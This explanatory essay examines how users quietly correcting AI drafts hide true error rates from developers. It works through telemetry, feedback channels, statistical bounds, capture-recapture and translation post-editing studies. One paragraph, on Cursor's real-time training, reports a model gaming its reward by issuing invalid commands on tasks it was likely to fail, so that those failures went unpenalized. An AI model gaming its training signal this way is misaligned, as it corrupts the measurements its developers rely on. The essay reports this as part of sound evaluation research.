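# How silent human correction of AI output hides error rates from developers

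## From a faulty output to the developer's records

People use AI systems to translate documents, write computer code and draft letters, and the output often needs correcting before they can use it. Silent correction happens when a user fixes a faulty output without reporting the failure to the developer. The developer sees that a customer asked for a text, received one and kept it, which is also what it would see if the text had been right.

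The draft is what the model produced, and the final text is what the user kept, sent, signed or committed (programmers "commit" code when they save a finished change to a project's history). Silent correction improves only the final text, so a developer that judges its model by final texts, or by how satisfied users seem with them, is measuring the model and the user together. Much of what developers know about everyday use comes from telemetry, the usage data that a product records automatically and sends to its developer. What telemetry records depends on the product, as three ordinary corrections show.

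### Three everyday corrections

A translator is working on an English contract for a German client. The translation program splits the contract into segments, usually a sentence each, and a machine translation engine drafts a translation of each one. In one clause, the engine translates "consideration", which in contract law means what each side gives in return, as the German word for taking something into account. The translator types the correct term over it and confirms the segment. In memoQ, one such program, the Confirm command saves the translation in the working translation memory and moves to the next segment, according to the help page *Ribbons*. A translation memory is a database of past sentences paired with their approved translations, and it belongs to the translator or the client.

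That step does not send the correction back to the engine. A user of Trados Studio, another translation program, asked on the maker's forum why machine-translated segments came back unimproved in the next file after careful editing. Nagy (2024), a quality engineer at the company, replied in *NMT segments* that the user could not train the engine in that setup and, without a translation memory set to store the edits, would get the same results "over and over, not corrected".

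Whether the engine's developer learns anything depends on the contract. Under DeepL's *Privacy Policy*, the company trains its models for a limited period on texts from its free translator and any corrections users make to the suggestions. It deletes paying subscribers' texts once it has delivered the translation and does not use them to improve the service. Google Cloud holds text sent to its translation service briefly in memory and does not train on it. DeepL's (2024) terms for the free service forbid confidential or personal content, which pushes professional translators towards the paid version. The developer is therefore least likely to receive corrections from the people best able to make them.

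The programmer's case looks better documented. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, suggests a few lines while the programmer types. The suggestion contains a loop that should stop before the last position in a list but runs one step too far. The programmer accepts the suggestion, notices the error and changes one character in the condition to fix it. Under the definitions GitHub publishes for the usage figures it gives business customers, the acceptance adds one to the count of accepted suggestions, and the inserted lines add to the count of lines added. The count of deleted lines currently comes only from edits by Copilot's agents (modes in which the software changes files itself), so it misses lines that the programmer deletes by hand. Small choices of definition also affect the acceptance count. For example, it includes code copied with the Copy button but not the same code copied with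 Ctrl+C.

The programmer's manager then sees an acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that users accept. In its guidance, GitHub says a high rate is a sign that suggestions are relevant and useful, and recommends using the trend to judge whether developers trust the output. Accepting the suggestion with the faulty loop raises the rate as much as accepting a correct one.

A clerk in a city office asks Copilot in Word for a letter refusing a parking permit. Four paragraphs are fine, but the fifth gives the wrong deadline for an appeal. Microsoft's *Draft and add content with Copilot in Word* says a user can then keep the draft, discard it, regenerate it or refine it with a further instruction. The clerk keeps it because most of it is good, and rewrites the fifth paragraph by hand. Microsoft's *Welcome to Copilot in Word* directs users to report problems with the thumbs-up and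 thumbs-down buttons, but the clerk presses neither, so the only judgement the clerk has given inside the product is "keep".

### Where the edit goes

In all three cases the user made an edit that the developer could have learned from. That information can go missing in quite different ways, and a remedy for one does little for another.

Sometimes the product never records the edit. If the clerk had copied the letter out of a chatbot and corrected it in a separate word processor, the chatbot's maker would have the draft but not the final text. Developers also miss edits when telemetry doesn't reach them. Most of Copilot's usage figures come from the programmer's editor, and GitHub warns that users must have telemetry switched on and that network settings can block it.

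In other cases a system does store the edit, but the edit stays with the customer. The plainest example is a translation memory, which may hold thousands of corrected sentences. A client who had also kept the machine's drafts could compare the two and work out how often the engine went wrong, but the engine's developer could not. Contracts can have the same effect even where text passes through the developer's servers. Under a policy that took effect on April 24, 2026, GitHub may train on outputs that individual Copilot users have accepted or modified, unless they opt out, but not on the data of business and enterprise customers. There are good reasons for such restrictions, since a law firm does not want its contracts in a training set, but they also keep evidence of errors from the developer.

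The third possibility is that the edit reaches the developer but nobody counts it as a failure. Developers often want edits as training material. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes a log in which each entry holds the context, the model's response and the user's edited version. A developer can train the model to produce the edited version, train it to prefer the edited version over the original, or treat the amount of editing as a cost for the model to reduce. The first two methods never produce an error count. The cost is closer to one, but it measures how much text changed, not how wrong the text was. Correcting a deadline from 14 days to 30 changes two characters, while rewriting a correct paragraph in a warmer tone may replace every word. The second change is a preferential edit, meaning one made for taste or style to text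 that was not wrong, and an edit log mixes such edits with real repairs. When the user changes nothing, Misra and colleagues record an "empty edit" with a cost of zero, whether the user checked the text and found it sound or never read it.

Some developers do treat what happens after a user accepts an output as evidence. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the coding tool Cursor, describes training the company's model on users' reactions and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the measure of whether the model's edits persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These figures are changes between versions, so they don't show how many edits failed to persist. Some failures also went uncounted on the developer's side, because the training system at first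 discarded any example in which the model had issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since those failures were not penalized until the engineers began to count them.

### The channels by which failures reach a developer

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a user deliberately sends, such as a rating or a bug report. Implicit feedback is what a developer infers from behaviour, such as an edit, a deletion or a follow-up message that rephrases the request. Implicit feedback is appealing because asking users for their opinion interrupts them. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) start from this point in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They looked for implicit feedback in two large collections of chatbot conversations and tested whether a model could learn from what the users had written. The content of the feedback improved results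 on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Implicit feedback is plentiful, but it is a noisy guide to what went wrong.

The table sets out the main channels and the effect of silent correction on each.

| Channel | What it carries | Effect of silent correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one output | The faulty draft gets no rating, or a good one because the rest was useful |
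| Complaints and bug reports | A user's description of a fault, often with an example | The fault never enters the support queue |
| Telemetry | Acceptances, completed tasks, time spent, return visits | The draft counts as accepted and the task as completed |
| Stored edits | The draft beside the final text | The evidence exists, if the developer receives it and can tell repairs from preferential edits |
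| Incident reports | A record of a fault that affected many users or caused harm | The user removes the fault before it causes harm, so there is no incident |
| Tests before release | Results on tasks that the developer chose | No direct effect, but faults that nobody reported are less likely to become test tasks |

Developers know that the first two channels capture little. In a January 2026 guide to testing AI agents, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls user feedback "sparse and self-selected" and adds that it leans towards severe problems and rarely explains them. A wrong term that takes four seconds to fix is about the least likely error to be reported. Anthropic also says that monitoring live systems shows how agents really perform, but that it lacks ground truth for grading. Monitoring can show that the clerk kept the letter, but someone has to look up the rules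 on appeals to check whether the deadline in it is right.

Silent correction can also indirectly affect tests run before release, even though no user edits the output before it is graded. A guide from Anthropic recommends that teams begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and that teams with a product already in use look for them in the bug tracker and the support queue. This is sensible advice, but it means that a fault every user repairs without comment is unlikely to become a test. The guide's other methods, in which staff read transcripts or trained raters grade outputs, do not depend on complaints, but they are slow and expensive.

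An incident at Anthropic shows how much developers can depend on users who report faulty output. In September 2025, the company's public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), recorded a period of degraded answers that the company later traced to three bugs. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the company's explanation of why the bugs were hard to find. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not reported as feedback. Under such rules, a user's report adds to the error count and also makes it easier for an engineer to look at the faulty output.

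The second episode concerned Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in March and April 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one of three faulty changes caused the tool to discard its earlier reasoning on every turn of a resumed session, which made it forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of test and use by the company's own staff. At first the company found users' reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback, but it later credited the people who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with making the diagnosis possible. Complaints eventually helped the company find these faults, which were widespread and persistent, but people have much less reason to report a scattered error that each of them can fix in a moment.

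### Errors nobody notices, and users who give up

A lack of complaints has at least two explanations other than silent correction, which requires that someone saw the fault and repaired it. The user may not have noticed the error, so it remains in the final text. Or the user may have noticed that the output was poor and stopped using the tool, so there is no corrected text. Unnoticed errors harm whoever relies on the text. When users leave, the developer loses customers, and the loss may show up in usage figures. Silent corrections take up the user's time without lowering those figures.

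*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) gives the largest count of unreported failures. The study used an AI model to label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The model marked 62,557 as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem; 12% were plainly visible, and the rest were mixed. The patterns behind the invisible failures include the "confidence trap", in which the user accepts a confident wrong answer, and the "walkaway", the most common pattern, in which the conversation stops abruptly without explanation.

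A conversation log does not record what users do after the conversation, so the 79% cannot be read as the rate of silent correction. Someone who copied a flawed cover letter into a document and fixed it there looks the same in the log as someone who gave up in annoyance. In addition, 63% of the conversations contained only one user message, so those users wrote nothing after seeing the answer. When Potts and Sudhof excluded these conversations, the invisible share of failures fell to 50%. They also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old single messages and found far fewer failures. Most of these were still invisible, though no user had responded to the new answers. The study is good evidence that a developer who waits for complaints will miss at least half of the failures in chat, but it cannot distinguish users who repaired the output from those who believed it or left.

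### Why the developer needs the true error rate

Silent correction hides the true error rate, which is the share of drafts that contain an error when checked against the source or the task before anyone edits them. The more errors users miss or notice but don't report, the further the error rate in the developer's records falls below the true one.

Developers use error rates most often to compare versions. Suppose a new translation engine gets more legal terms wrong than the old one, and translators fix them all. Clients receive equally good contracts, ratings hold steady, and the developer concludes that the update did no harm. In the Claude Code episode, Anthropic had spent several weeks testing an instruction meant to shorten answers and found no decline. During the later investigation, a broader set of tests showed a drop of 3%. Differences of that size matter to a developer choosing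 between two versions, but they are easy to miss in users' reactions.

The developer also needs to know where the errors are. Complaints over-represent severe and baffling faults and under-represent those that a competent user can fix immediately. If the engine handles instruction manuals well but contract law badly, legal translators will know long before the developer does, and the developer may focus its next round of training on something else.

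The most serious mistake is to use the records to decide where human review can stop. For example, the city office might send out AI-drafted letters for a year, with a clerk checking and correcting each one, and receive almost no complaints. The vendor's figures would also look good, because the office kept nearly every draft. This record describes letters the clerk had corrected, but a manager could reasonably take it as evidence that the letters no longer need a reader. Without the clerk, every wrong deadline in a draft would be sent to the recipient.

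## The arithmetic of an error rate measured after correction

The vendor of the city office's software may have data on complaints, edits and judgements of the finished letters. An error rate estimated from any of these depends on both the true error rate and what users do, and simple arithmetic shows how far the estimate can be from the true rate.

### One thousand drafts

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 drafts, each either faulty or sound, 100 are faulty, so the true error rate, e, is 10%. Users notice and fix the error in 70 of the faulty drafts, so the detection rate, d, is 70%. They report 2 of those 70 to the developer, so the reporting rate, r, is just under 3%. They also edit 200 of the 900 sound drafts for taste, a share, u, of about 22%. For now, we assume that users fix every error they notice and report only real errors.

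A fault appears among the complaints only if the draft contains an error, the user notices it and the user then reports it. The reported rate is therefore the product of the three shares:

reported rate = e × d × r = 0.10 × 0.70 × 2/70 = 0.2%

An error reaches the final text when the user misses it, which gives the residual error rate:

residual error rate = e × (1 − d) = 0.10 × 0.30 = 3%

The edit log counts repairs and preferential edits together:

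share of drafts edited = e × d + (1 − e) × u = 0.07 + 0.20 = 27%

That leaves 68 silent corrections, or e × d × (1 − r) as a share of drafts.

Complaints understate the true rate of 10% by a factor of 50, and final texts by a factor of more than three. The edit log overstates it here, but would show only 7% if users left every sound draft alone. The log gives the right total only if there happen to be as many preferential edits as missed errors, which here would mean 30 such edits instead of 200.

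The formula for the residual rate also shows how much errors increase when users no longer correct the output. The error rate in the final texts rises from e × (1 − d) to e, a factor of 1/(1 − d). With a detection rate of 70%, it rises from 3% to 10%. If users had caught 95% of errors, the final texts would have looked nearly perfect, and removing the users' corrections would have multiplied the errors by 20.

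Real drafts are more complicated than this. A long contract can contain several errors, and a translator may fix one and miss another, leaving the text corrected but still faulty. Some users notice a small error and leave it. Such cases change the totals, but they don't give the developer a new way to measure e.

### A better model with less watchful users

The developer releases a new version, and only 50 of the next 1,000 drafts are faulty. Users check less carefully than before, perhaps because they have come to trust the tool, and they notice 20 of the 50 errors. The reporting rate and users' tendency to rewrite drafts don't change.

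| Measure | Formula | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | e | 10% | 5% |
| Detection rate | d | 70% | 40% |
| Errors corrected, as a share of drafts | e × d | 7% | 2% |
| Reported rate | e × d × r | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| Share of drafts edited | e × d + (1 − e) × u | 27% | 23% |
| Residual error rate | e × (1 − d) | 3% | 3% |

True errors have fallen by half and corrected errors by 71%, but residual errors have not fallen. A developer that counted corrected errors would overstate its progress, and a client who looked only at finished texts would see no improvement. The total number of edits in the log has fallen by about a seventh, because most of them are preferential edits, whose number has hardly changed.

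The measures can also improve when the model gets worse. If 120 drafts are faulty and users notice half of them, corrected errors drop from 70 to 60. Reports fall in the same proportion, and the share of drafts edited falls from 27% to just under 26%. All the data the developer receives suggests a better model, although the true error rate has risen by a fifth and the final texts contain twice as many errors as before. This happens whenever the detection rate falls proportionally further than the error rate rises. Comparing versions by corrections is reliable only if d has stayed the same, and measuring d takes a separate experiment with seeded errors, known mistakes placed in the output on purpose.

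### Why a larger log does not help

A developer that has only complaints to go on knows the product e × d × r but not the individual factors. A reported rate of 0.2% is consistent with the example above. It is equally consistent with a model that errs in 0.4% of drafts, if users notice half the errors and report all of those, or with a model that errs in half its drafts, if users notice a fifth of the errors and report one in fifty of those.

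Collecting more complaints makes the estimate of the reported rate more precise, but it doesn't separate the true error rate from the shares of errors that users notice and report. Two complaints in 1,000 drafts give a 95% confidence interval for the reported rate of roughly 0.02% to 0.7%. With 2,000 complaints in a million drafts, the interval narrows to between 0.19% and 0.21%, but the developer still can't tell a true error rate of 0.4% from one of 50%. An outside estimate of the reporting rate would help, but when that rate is low, a mistake of a few percentage points can greatly change the implied error rate. If users notice 70% of errors, a reporting rate of 1% implies that 29% of drafts are faulty, while a rate of 5% implies that fewer than 6% are.

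Statisticians classify missing data by why they are missing. Suppose a product asks users whether a draft was right, and legal translators answer half as often as technical ones. If the answers within each group come from a random selection of drafts, the developer can calculate an error rate for each group and weight it by the group's size. These data are "missing at random", in the technical sense that the gaps depend only on recorded facts, such as the translator's group. Missing complaints are "missing not at random", because users rarely write in to say that a draft was sound, and they report some faults far more readily than others. Whether a report exists therefore depends on whether the draft was wrong and in what way, which is what the developer wants to know.

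*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on evaluating algorithms from incomplete records, defines the recorded label as Y = ZY\*, where Y\* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if someone observed it and 0 if nobody did. An unobserved fault is therefore recorded as a zero, just like a sound case. The paper gives exact answers if the outcomes are missing at random once the analyst accounts for the recorded facts, and if every kind of case has some chance of being observed. If the people who select the cases also use unrecorded information, it gives only a range, and only for certain ways of scoring errors. A complaint log contains less information than the paper's data because it doesn't record Z, which would show which drafts a user checked.

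### Checking only the suspicious cases

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they measure a diagnostic test's accuracy by comparing its results with a gold standard, a more reliable examination that is often expensive or invasive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA level is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so researchers have little information on how many men below it have cancer.

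The resulting distortion is called verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that when only patients with a positive result undergo the gold standard, the test's sensitivity (the share of ill people it detects) comes out too high and its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) too low. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980, which found that 26% had verification bias the researchers had not recognized. Another review, of 112 studies in major medical journals, found verification bias in 54%.

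In the example of the 1,000 drafts, the user's decision to edit corresponds to the blood test, and a check against the source corresponds to the biopsy. A developer that checks only the 270 edited drafts will find 70 faulty and 200 sound. It will calculate a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, because its sample excludes every draft that users left alone. Across all 1,000 drafts, users missed 30 faulty ones and left 700 of the 900 sound ones untouched, so the true figures are 70% and 78%.

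Begg and Greenes also devised a widely used correction. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes how the method uses the proportions of ill and healthy people among verified patients to calculate the numbers expected among unverified ones. With a single test, the analyst does this separately for positive and negative results. The developer might check a random half of the edited drafts and a random tenth of the unedited ones. On average, it would find 35 faulty drafts among the 135 edited ones checked and 3 among the 73 unedited ones. Pooling the two groups gives 38 out of 208, or 18%, which is far too high because edited drafts are over-represented. Scaling each group up to its full size gives the correct total of 70 + 30 = 100 faulty drafts.

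This works only if a draft's chance of being checked depended on the edit alone. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that results go wrong when other information about the patient also influenced who had the reference test. A developer would have the same problem if it could read drafts only from customers who had agreed to share them, and those customers had easier texts than the rest.

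The method also needs some checks on unedited drafts, which complaints never provide. Even with those checks, the estimate of missed errors depends on a handful of cases. About 1 in 25 random samples of 73 drafts would contain no faulty draft, and the developer would then estimate the true error rate at 7%. The simulation study that used the PSA example drew the conclusion in its title about this situation, where there are few false negatives.

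### Selective labels and what can still be bounded

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a form of missing data in which a person's decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. For example, we can observe whether a defendant fails to return to court only if a judge releases them on bail. The released defendants are not a random sample, and the judge may have acted on impressions that are not in the file.

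D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains the consequences with an example from work for a lending company. When the model would have refused a loan that an officer approved, the repayment record showed whether the model was right. When the model would have approved a loan that an officer refused, there was no repayment record. Without further assumptions, an analyst can only calculate a range for the model's performance, with one end assuming that all these refused applicants would have repaid and the other that all would have defaulted. The width of the range is (1 + ℓ) times the share of applicants whom the officers refused and the model would have approved, where ℓ is the cost of refusing a good borrower relative to the cost of lending to a bad one. This width does not depend on the number of records, so collecting more of the same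 kind does not narrow the range.

The same approach puts limits on the error rate of the 1,000 drafts. Complaints alone show that the rate is at least 0.2%, but they give no useful upper limit. Adding the edit log doesn't provide one, because the 730 unedited drafts could all contain errors that users missed. Suppose someone reliable checks the final texts and finds errors in 30 of them. Every faulty draft either still has its error in the final text or is among those that users edited, so the true error rate cannot exceed 3% + 27% = 30%. It must be at least 3.2%, because 30 errors survived and users reported 2 others. The gap between these limits is the 268 drafts that users edited without reporting anything.

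Assumptions can narrow that range. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops bounds for cases where unrecorded factors may have influenced both the past decisions and the outcomes, and uses the recorded facts to make those bounds more informative. For the drafts, a helpful assumption would be about preferential edits, which laboratory studies of translators have measured. If the developer could justify the claim that at most half of all edits are repairs, the ceiling would fall from 30% to 16.5%, though it would be only as reliable as that claim.

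Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which relies on some judges releasing more defendants than others. The analyst starts with the cases of the most lenient judge, for which most outcomes are known, and has the algorithm detain more of those defendants until it is as strict as another judge. The analyst can then compare how often defendants released by the algorithm and by that judge fail to appear. Differences between users could be used in a similar way. If a product assigns drafts to users at random, and the most watchful group repairs real errors in 9% of its drafts, the true error rate is at least about 9%. The developer still can't measure the errors that every user misses. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) deals with a similar gap. Methods that rely on disagreement between experts don't help where the experts all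 decide alike, and a model trained only on the observed outcomes has to extrapolate to the other cases.

Random assignment can also help a developer compare how people perform with different versions. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, consider trials in which chance determines whether a human decision-maker sees an AI recommendation. According to D'Amour's commentary, such a trial can measure the difference between people with the AI and people without it, but can only put bounds on how the AI would perform alone. Developers run similar trials, called A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users receive different versions of a product. If users behaved as before with the two versions in the table above, an A/B test would find errors in 3% of final texts for both. That result would be correct for users working with each model, but it would hide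 the fact that one model makes twice as many errors as the other.

Developers of writing tools have an advantage over courts and lenders. Nobody can discover whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court, but a reviewer can check a stored draft against its source months later. Developers can therefore use an audit sample, in which someone other than the user checks a random sample of drafts.

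### Two reviewers who miss the same errors

Reviewers also miss errors, and capture-recapture, a method from biology, can estimate how many. Researchers catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If many animals in the second batch carry marks, the population is probably small. The basic formula estimates the population by multiplying the sizes of the two catches and dividing by the number of animals caught both times.

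In the 1970s the mathematician George Pólya suggested the same calculation for proofreaders. Chandra Sekar and Deming had published the estimate in 1949, according to a 1976 editorial quoted in Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*, and demographers use it to count vital events such as births and deaths. It was introduced to software inspection in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

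Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, sets out Pólya's reasoning. Let N be the unknown number of errors, and suppose one proofreader finds any given error with probability p and another with probability q. They find about pN and qN errors. If they work independently, they have about pqN errors in common. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives an estimate of N, because p and q cancel out. This is useful for measuring a hidden error rate because it does not require knowing how good the reviewers are.

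Now let two reviewers read all 1,000 of the original drafts, of which 100 are faulty. The first finds 60 of the errors and the second finds 50, with 40 in common. The estimate is 60 × 50 / 40 = 75, which is 25 too few. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, present the method as a table with one unknown cell, for the errors that both inspectors missed. Filled in for this example, it looks like this:

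| | Second reviewer found the error | Second reviewer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found the error | 40 | 20 |
| First reviewer missed it | 10 | Estimate: 20 × 10 / 40 = 5. Truth: 30 |

The estimate fails because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose neither reviewer would ever notice 25 of the 100, for example a wrong legal term that looks right to anyone without legal training. Of the other 75, the first reviewer finds 80% and the second finds two-thirds, independently of each other, which produces exactly the counts in the table. The formula has correctly estimated the number of errors these reviewers could find. If the two had been independent across all 100 errors, they would have shared only 30, and the estimate would have been 60 × 50 / 30 = 100.

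A larger sample does not fix this underestimate either. Klazar proves that the estimate's relative error shrinks towards zero as the number of errors grows, provided the proofreaders work independently and each is equally likely to catch any error. With the reviewers in this example, the estimate would instead converge on about 7,500 errors for every 10,000 that exist.

Simpler calculations about repeated checks also go wrong when some errors are harder to catch than others. If each reading catches 90% of the remaining errors, four readings should leave one error in 10,000. Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, showed that when 90% is only an average over easy and hard errors, more errors must remain than this calculation predicts, because the early readings remove the easy ones. In the worst case in Tierney's table, four readings leave 22 times as many errors as expected.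 The table gives the standard deviation of detection rates in that case as 0.05, but its parameters imply about 0.10, and with 0.05 the factor would be closer to 3. Even a factor of 3 would matter to an office deciding how many people should read a letter.

El-Emam and Laitenberger tested capture-recapture on simulated inspections, running each of 48 settings 1,000 times. In a setting where all defects were equally easy to find and the inspectors found many of the same ones, the basic estimate had a median error of 3%. In two settings where difficulty varied widely, it underestimated the number of defects by 30% and 57%. When the inspectors found few defects, they often had none in common, which makes the formula divide by zero. This happened in 808 of the 1,000 runs in one such setting.

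The method also performed poorly on real inspections. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, used requirements documents with between 15 and 29 known defects, which six to eight people had inspected. They formed every possible team from those inspectors and compared each team's estimate with the known number of defects. With two inspectors, the basic estimate had a median error of −45%, a larger shortfall than the 25% in the example above. No estimator met their standard of accuracy with fewer than four inspectors. For four, they recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. They also tried correcting the two-inspector estimates for their usual shortfall. This brought the median close to the true number but tripled the variance, so individual estimates were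 too erratic to use.

If a developer uses two of its existing feedback channels as the two catches, instead of reviewers, the estimate will be too low when an error reported in one channel is more likely to be reported in the other. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they count cases of a disease from hospital records and official notifications. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often also responsible for the official notification, so a case in one database is more likely to be in the other. Checking for this dependence requires at least a third source.

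Thumbs-down ratings and support tickets are likely to be even more closely linked, since an annoyed user may send both. In the original example scaled up to 100,000 drafts, 10,000 are faulty and users report 200 of them. If 150 of the faulty drafts received a thumbs-down, 100 led to a ticket and 50 led to both, the formula gives 150 × 100 / 50 = 300 faulty drafts. The developer would estimate the error rate at 0.3% instead of 10%.

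## Laboratory studies of translators who correct machine output

Translation researchers have recorded corrections to machine output for longer than anyone else. They study post-editing, which is correcting machine translation to a required standard, usually as paid work. In a typical experiment, they keep the draft and the final text, and specialists then judge which changes the draft needed, information that developers rarely have.

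### Time, keystrokes and thought

Much of this research relies on Hans Krings's distinction between three kinds of effort in post-editing, from a study published in German in 1994 and in English in 2001. *A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections* (Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin, 2019) defines all three. Technical effort is the work of making the changes, which researchers can measure in keystrokes. Cognitive effort is the thought that goes into finding an error and planning the correction. Temporal effort is the time the editor spends, including the time taken by the other two.

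The amount of thought a correction takes can differ from the amount of typing. An editor may see at once that a sentence is in the wrong order and then have to retype most of it, or may puzzle over a legal term for a minute and replace it in a second. The final text doesn't show the editor's thinking or any words the editor typed and then deleted.

A keystroke log records typing and pauses. Researchers take long pauses as a sign of thought, but they can't tell from the log whether the editor was planning the next change, checking the last one or doing something else. Editing time is also noisy, which matters for companies that record it in production. In one experiment described below, the software recorded a translator spending 1,482 seconds per word on one passage, presumably because of an interruption.

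### Scoring a draft against its corrected version

The usual measure of how much an editor changed is HTER, the human-targeted translation edit rate. It is the smallest number of edits that would turn the machine translation into its post-edited version, divided by the number of words in that version. Inserting, deleting or replacing one word counts as one edit, and so does moving a block of words. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) presented HTER alongside a simpler measure, TER, which compares the machine translation with an independently written one.

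One of their examples shows how TER and HTER differ. The machine's version is "This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". An independent translator wrote "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times". Turning the first into the second requires moving "this week", replacing both words of "the Saudis" and inserting "American". Those four edits over 13 words give a TER of 31%. Yet the machine's sentence is fluent, and its meaning lacks only "American". An editor would need to add just that word, which gives an HTER of 1/13, or 8%.

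The score against an independent translation is higher because most sentences have many correct translations. The independent translator chose one of them, and TER counts every difference in wording as if it were an error. An editor who starts from the machine's wording can keep whatever is acceptable.

Snover and colleagues measured edit rates for two machine systems' English translations of 100 Arabic sentences. The average rate was 49.6% against the closest of four independent translations and 33.5% against the corrected machine output, about a third lower. In both cases they divided the number of edits by the average length of the independent translations, so editors could not lower the rate by writing longer sentences. The systems came from a 2004 evaluation, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but the reason for the gap still applies.

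The editors in the experiment had learned how the measure works and were trying to make as few changes as possible. Snover and colleagues warn that editors without that aim produce much higher scores. This matters when estimating an error rate from users' edits, because ordinary users don't have that aim.

The editors also missed some errors. A second group checked the corrected sentences without seeing the machine's version. They changed another 0.63 words per sentence on average, mostly to fix small slips such as wrong verb tenses, and the average HTER rose. An overlooked error appears in both the draft and the final text, so it adds nothing to the score. If the editor in the example had not noticed that "American" was missing, the HTER would have been zero.

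### How many edits repair an error

HTER equals the amount of error in a draft only if editors fix everything that is wrong and nothing else. Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, tested this with five translation students, who corrected the same Finnish machine translation of a 385-word English text from the BBC on how readers can send it material. The students had instructions to do "light" post-editing, which means keeping as much of the machine's text as possible and changing only errors of meaning, grammar or spelling. For every edited word, the researchers judged whether the result was correct and whether the draft had needed the change.

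The students made 679 edits. Of these, 377 (56%) repaired an error, and 235 (just over 34%) were correct but unnecessary. Another 36 introduced an error into correct text. In 20 cases the student tried to fix a real error and failed, and the other 11 combined necessary and unnecessary changes. In all, 40% of the edits changed text that was already correct. The students had been told to avoid these preferential edits, which inflate an edit log in the previous section's arithmetic.

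The students also missed 36 words that needed correcting. Excluding the 11 mixed edits, the draft therefore needed about 433 changes, of which the students attempted 92% and got 87% right. These are high rates for a detection task, though the text was short and the students had no other task.

Some kinds of edit were better evidence of an error than others. The necessary edits included 84% of the insertions, 70% of the changes to word endings and 67% of the word substitutions, while 80% of the changes in word order and 70% of the deletions were unnecessary. Finnish word order is fairly free, and most of the deleted words were pronouns that Finnish speakers can leave out. A developer could use such patterns to give some edits less weight, but would need a separate study for each language.

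Whether an edit is unnecessary also depends on the standard required. The machine had translated "you" sometimes as a singular and sometimes as a plural. Koponen and Salmi classed edits that fixed this inconsistency as unnecessary because the task was light post-editing, but they note that consistency would matter more in a full edit. A client paying for a publishable text might well call the inconsistency an error.

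De Almeida's doctoral thesis at Dublin City University, *Translating the post-editor* (2013), found a smaller share of preferential edits in post-editing into two Romance languages. According to Koponen and Salmi, preferential changes made up 16% to 25% of the cases analysed, depending on the language. Editors failed to make an essential change in 11% to 15% of cases and introduced an error in about 5%.

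The 2019 follow-up to Koponen and Salmi's pilot study used the same text with 33 students, logged their keystrokes and compared three types of translation system. A rule-based system applies grammar rules and dictionaries written by people, a statistical system picks likely phrases from a collection of past translations, and a neural system uses a neural network trained on such a collection. Each student edited nine sentences from each type of system.

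| | Neural | Statistical | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits per 100 words | 42.6 | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| Repaired an error | 60% | 67% | 34% |
| Correct but unnecessary | 35% | 26% | 61% |
| Tried to repair an error and failed | 3% | 4% | 2% |
| Introduced an error into sound text | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| Unedited words that needed a change | 2.2% | 2.7% | 3.3% |

The students edited the rule-based output most, although it needed the least correction. Edits that addressed a real error, successfully or not, numbered about 16 per 100 words for the rule-based system, 27 for the neural one and 30 for the statistical one. A developer who compared the three systems by edit rate would have ranked the one with the fewest errors last.

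Pronouns were the main cause. The rule-based system translated every "you" as a plural and kept all 31 subject pronouns from the English, while the neural system kept 4. The rule-based output was grammatical but stilted, and the students deleted the pronouns or changed the plurals to singulars. Part of the effect came from the experiment's design, since each student's text mixed sentences from three systems that handled "you" differently. Even so, the students' edits reflected how natural the text sounded as well as whether it was correct.

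Correcting the neural output took more keystrokes per word than correcting the rule-based output in the first two thirds of the text, but slightly fewer in the last third. Two researchers independently assessed most of the texts. They agreed 95% of the time on whether an edit was correct, but only 90% of the time on whether it was necessary.

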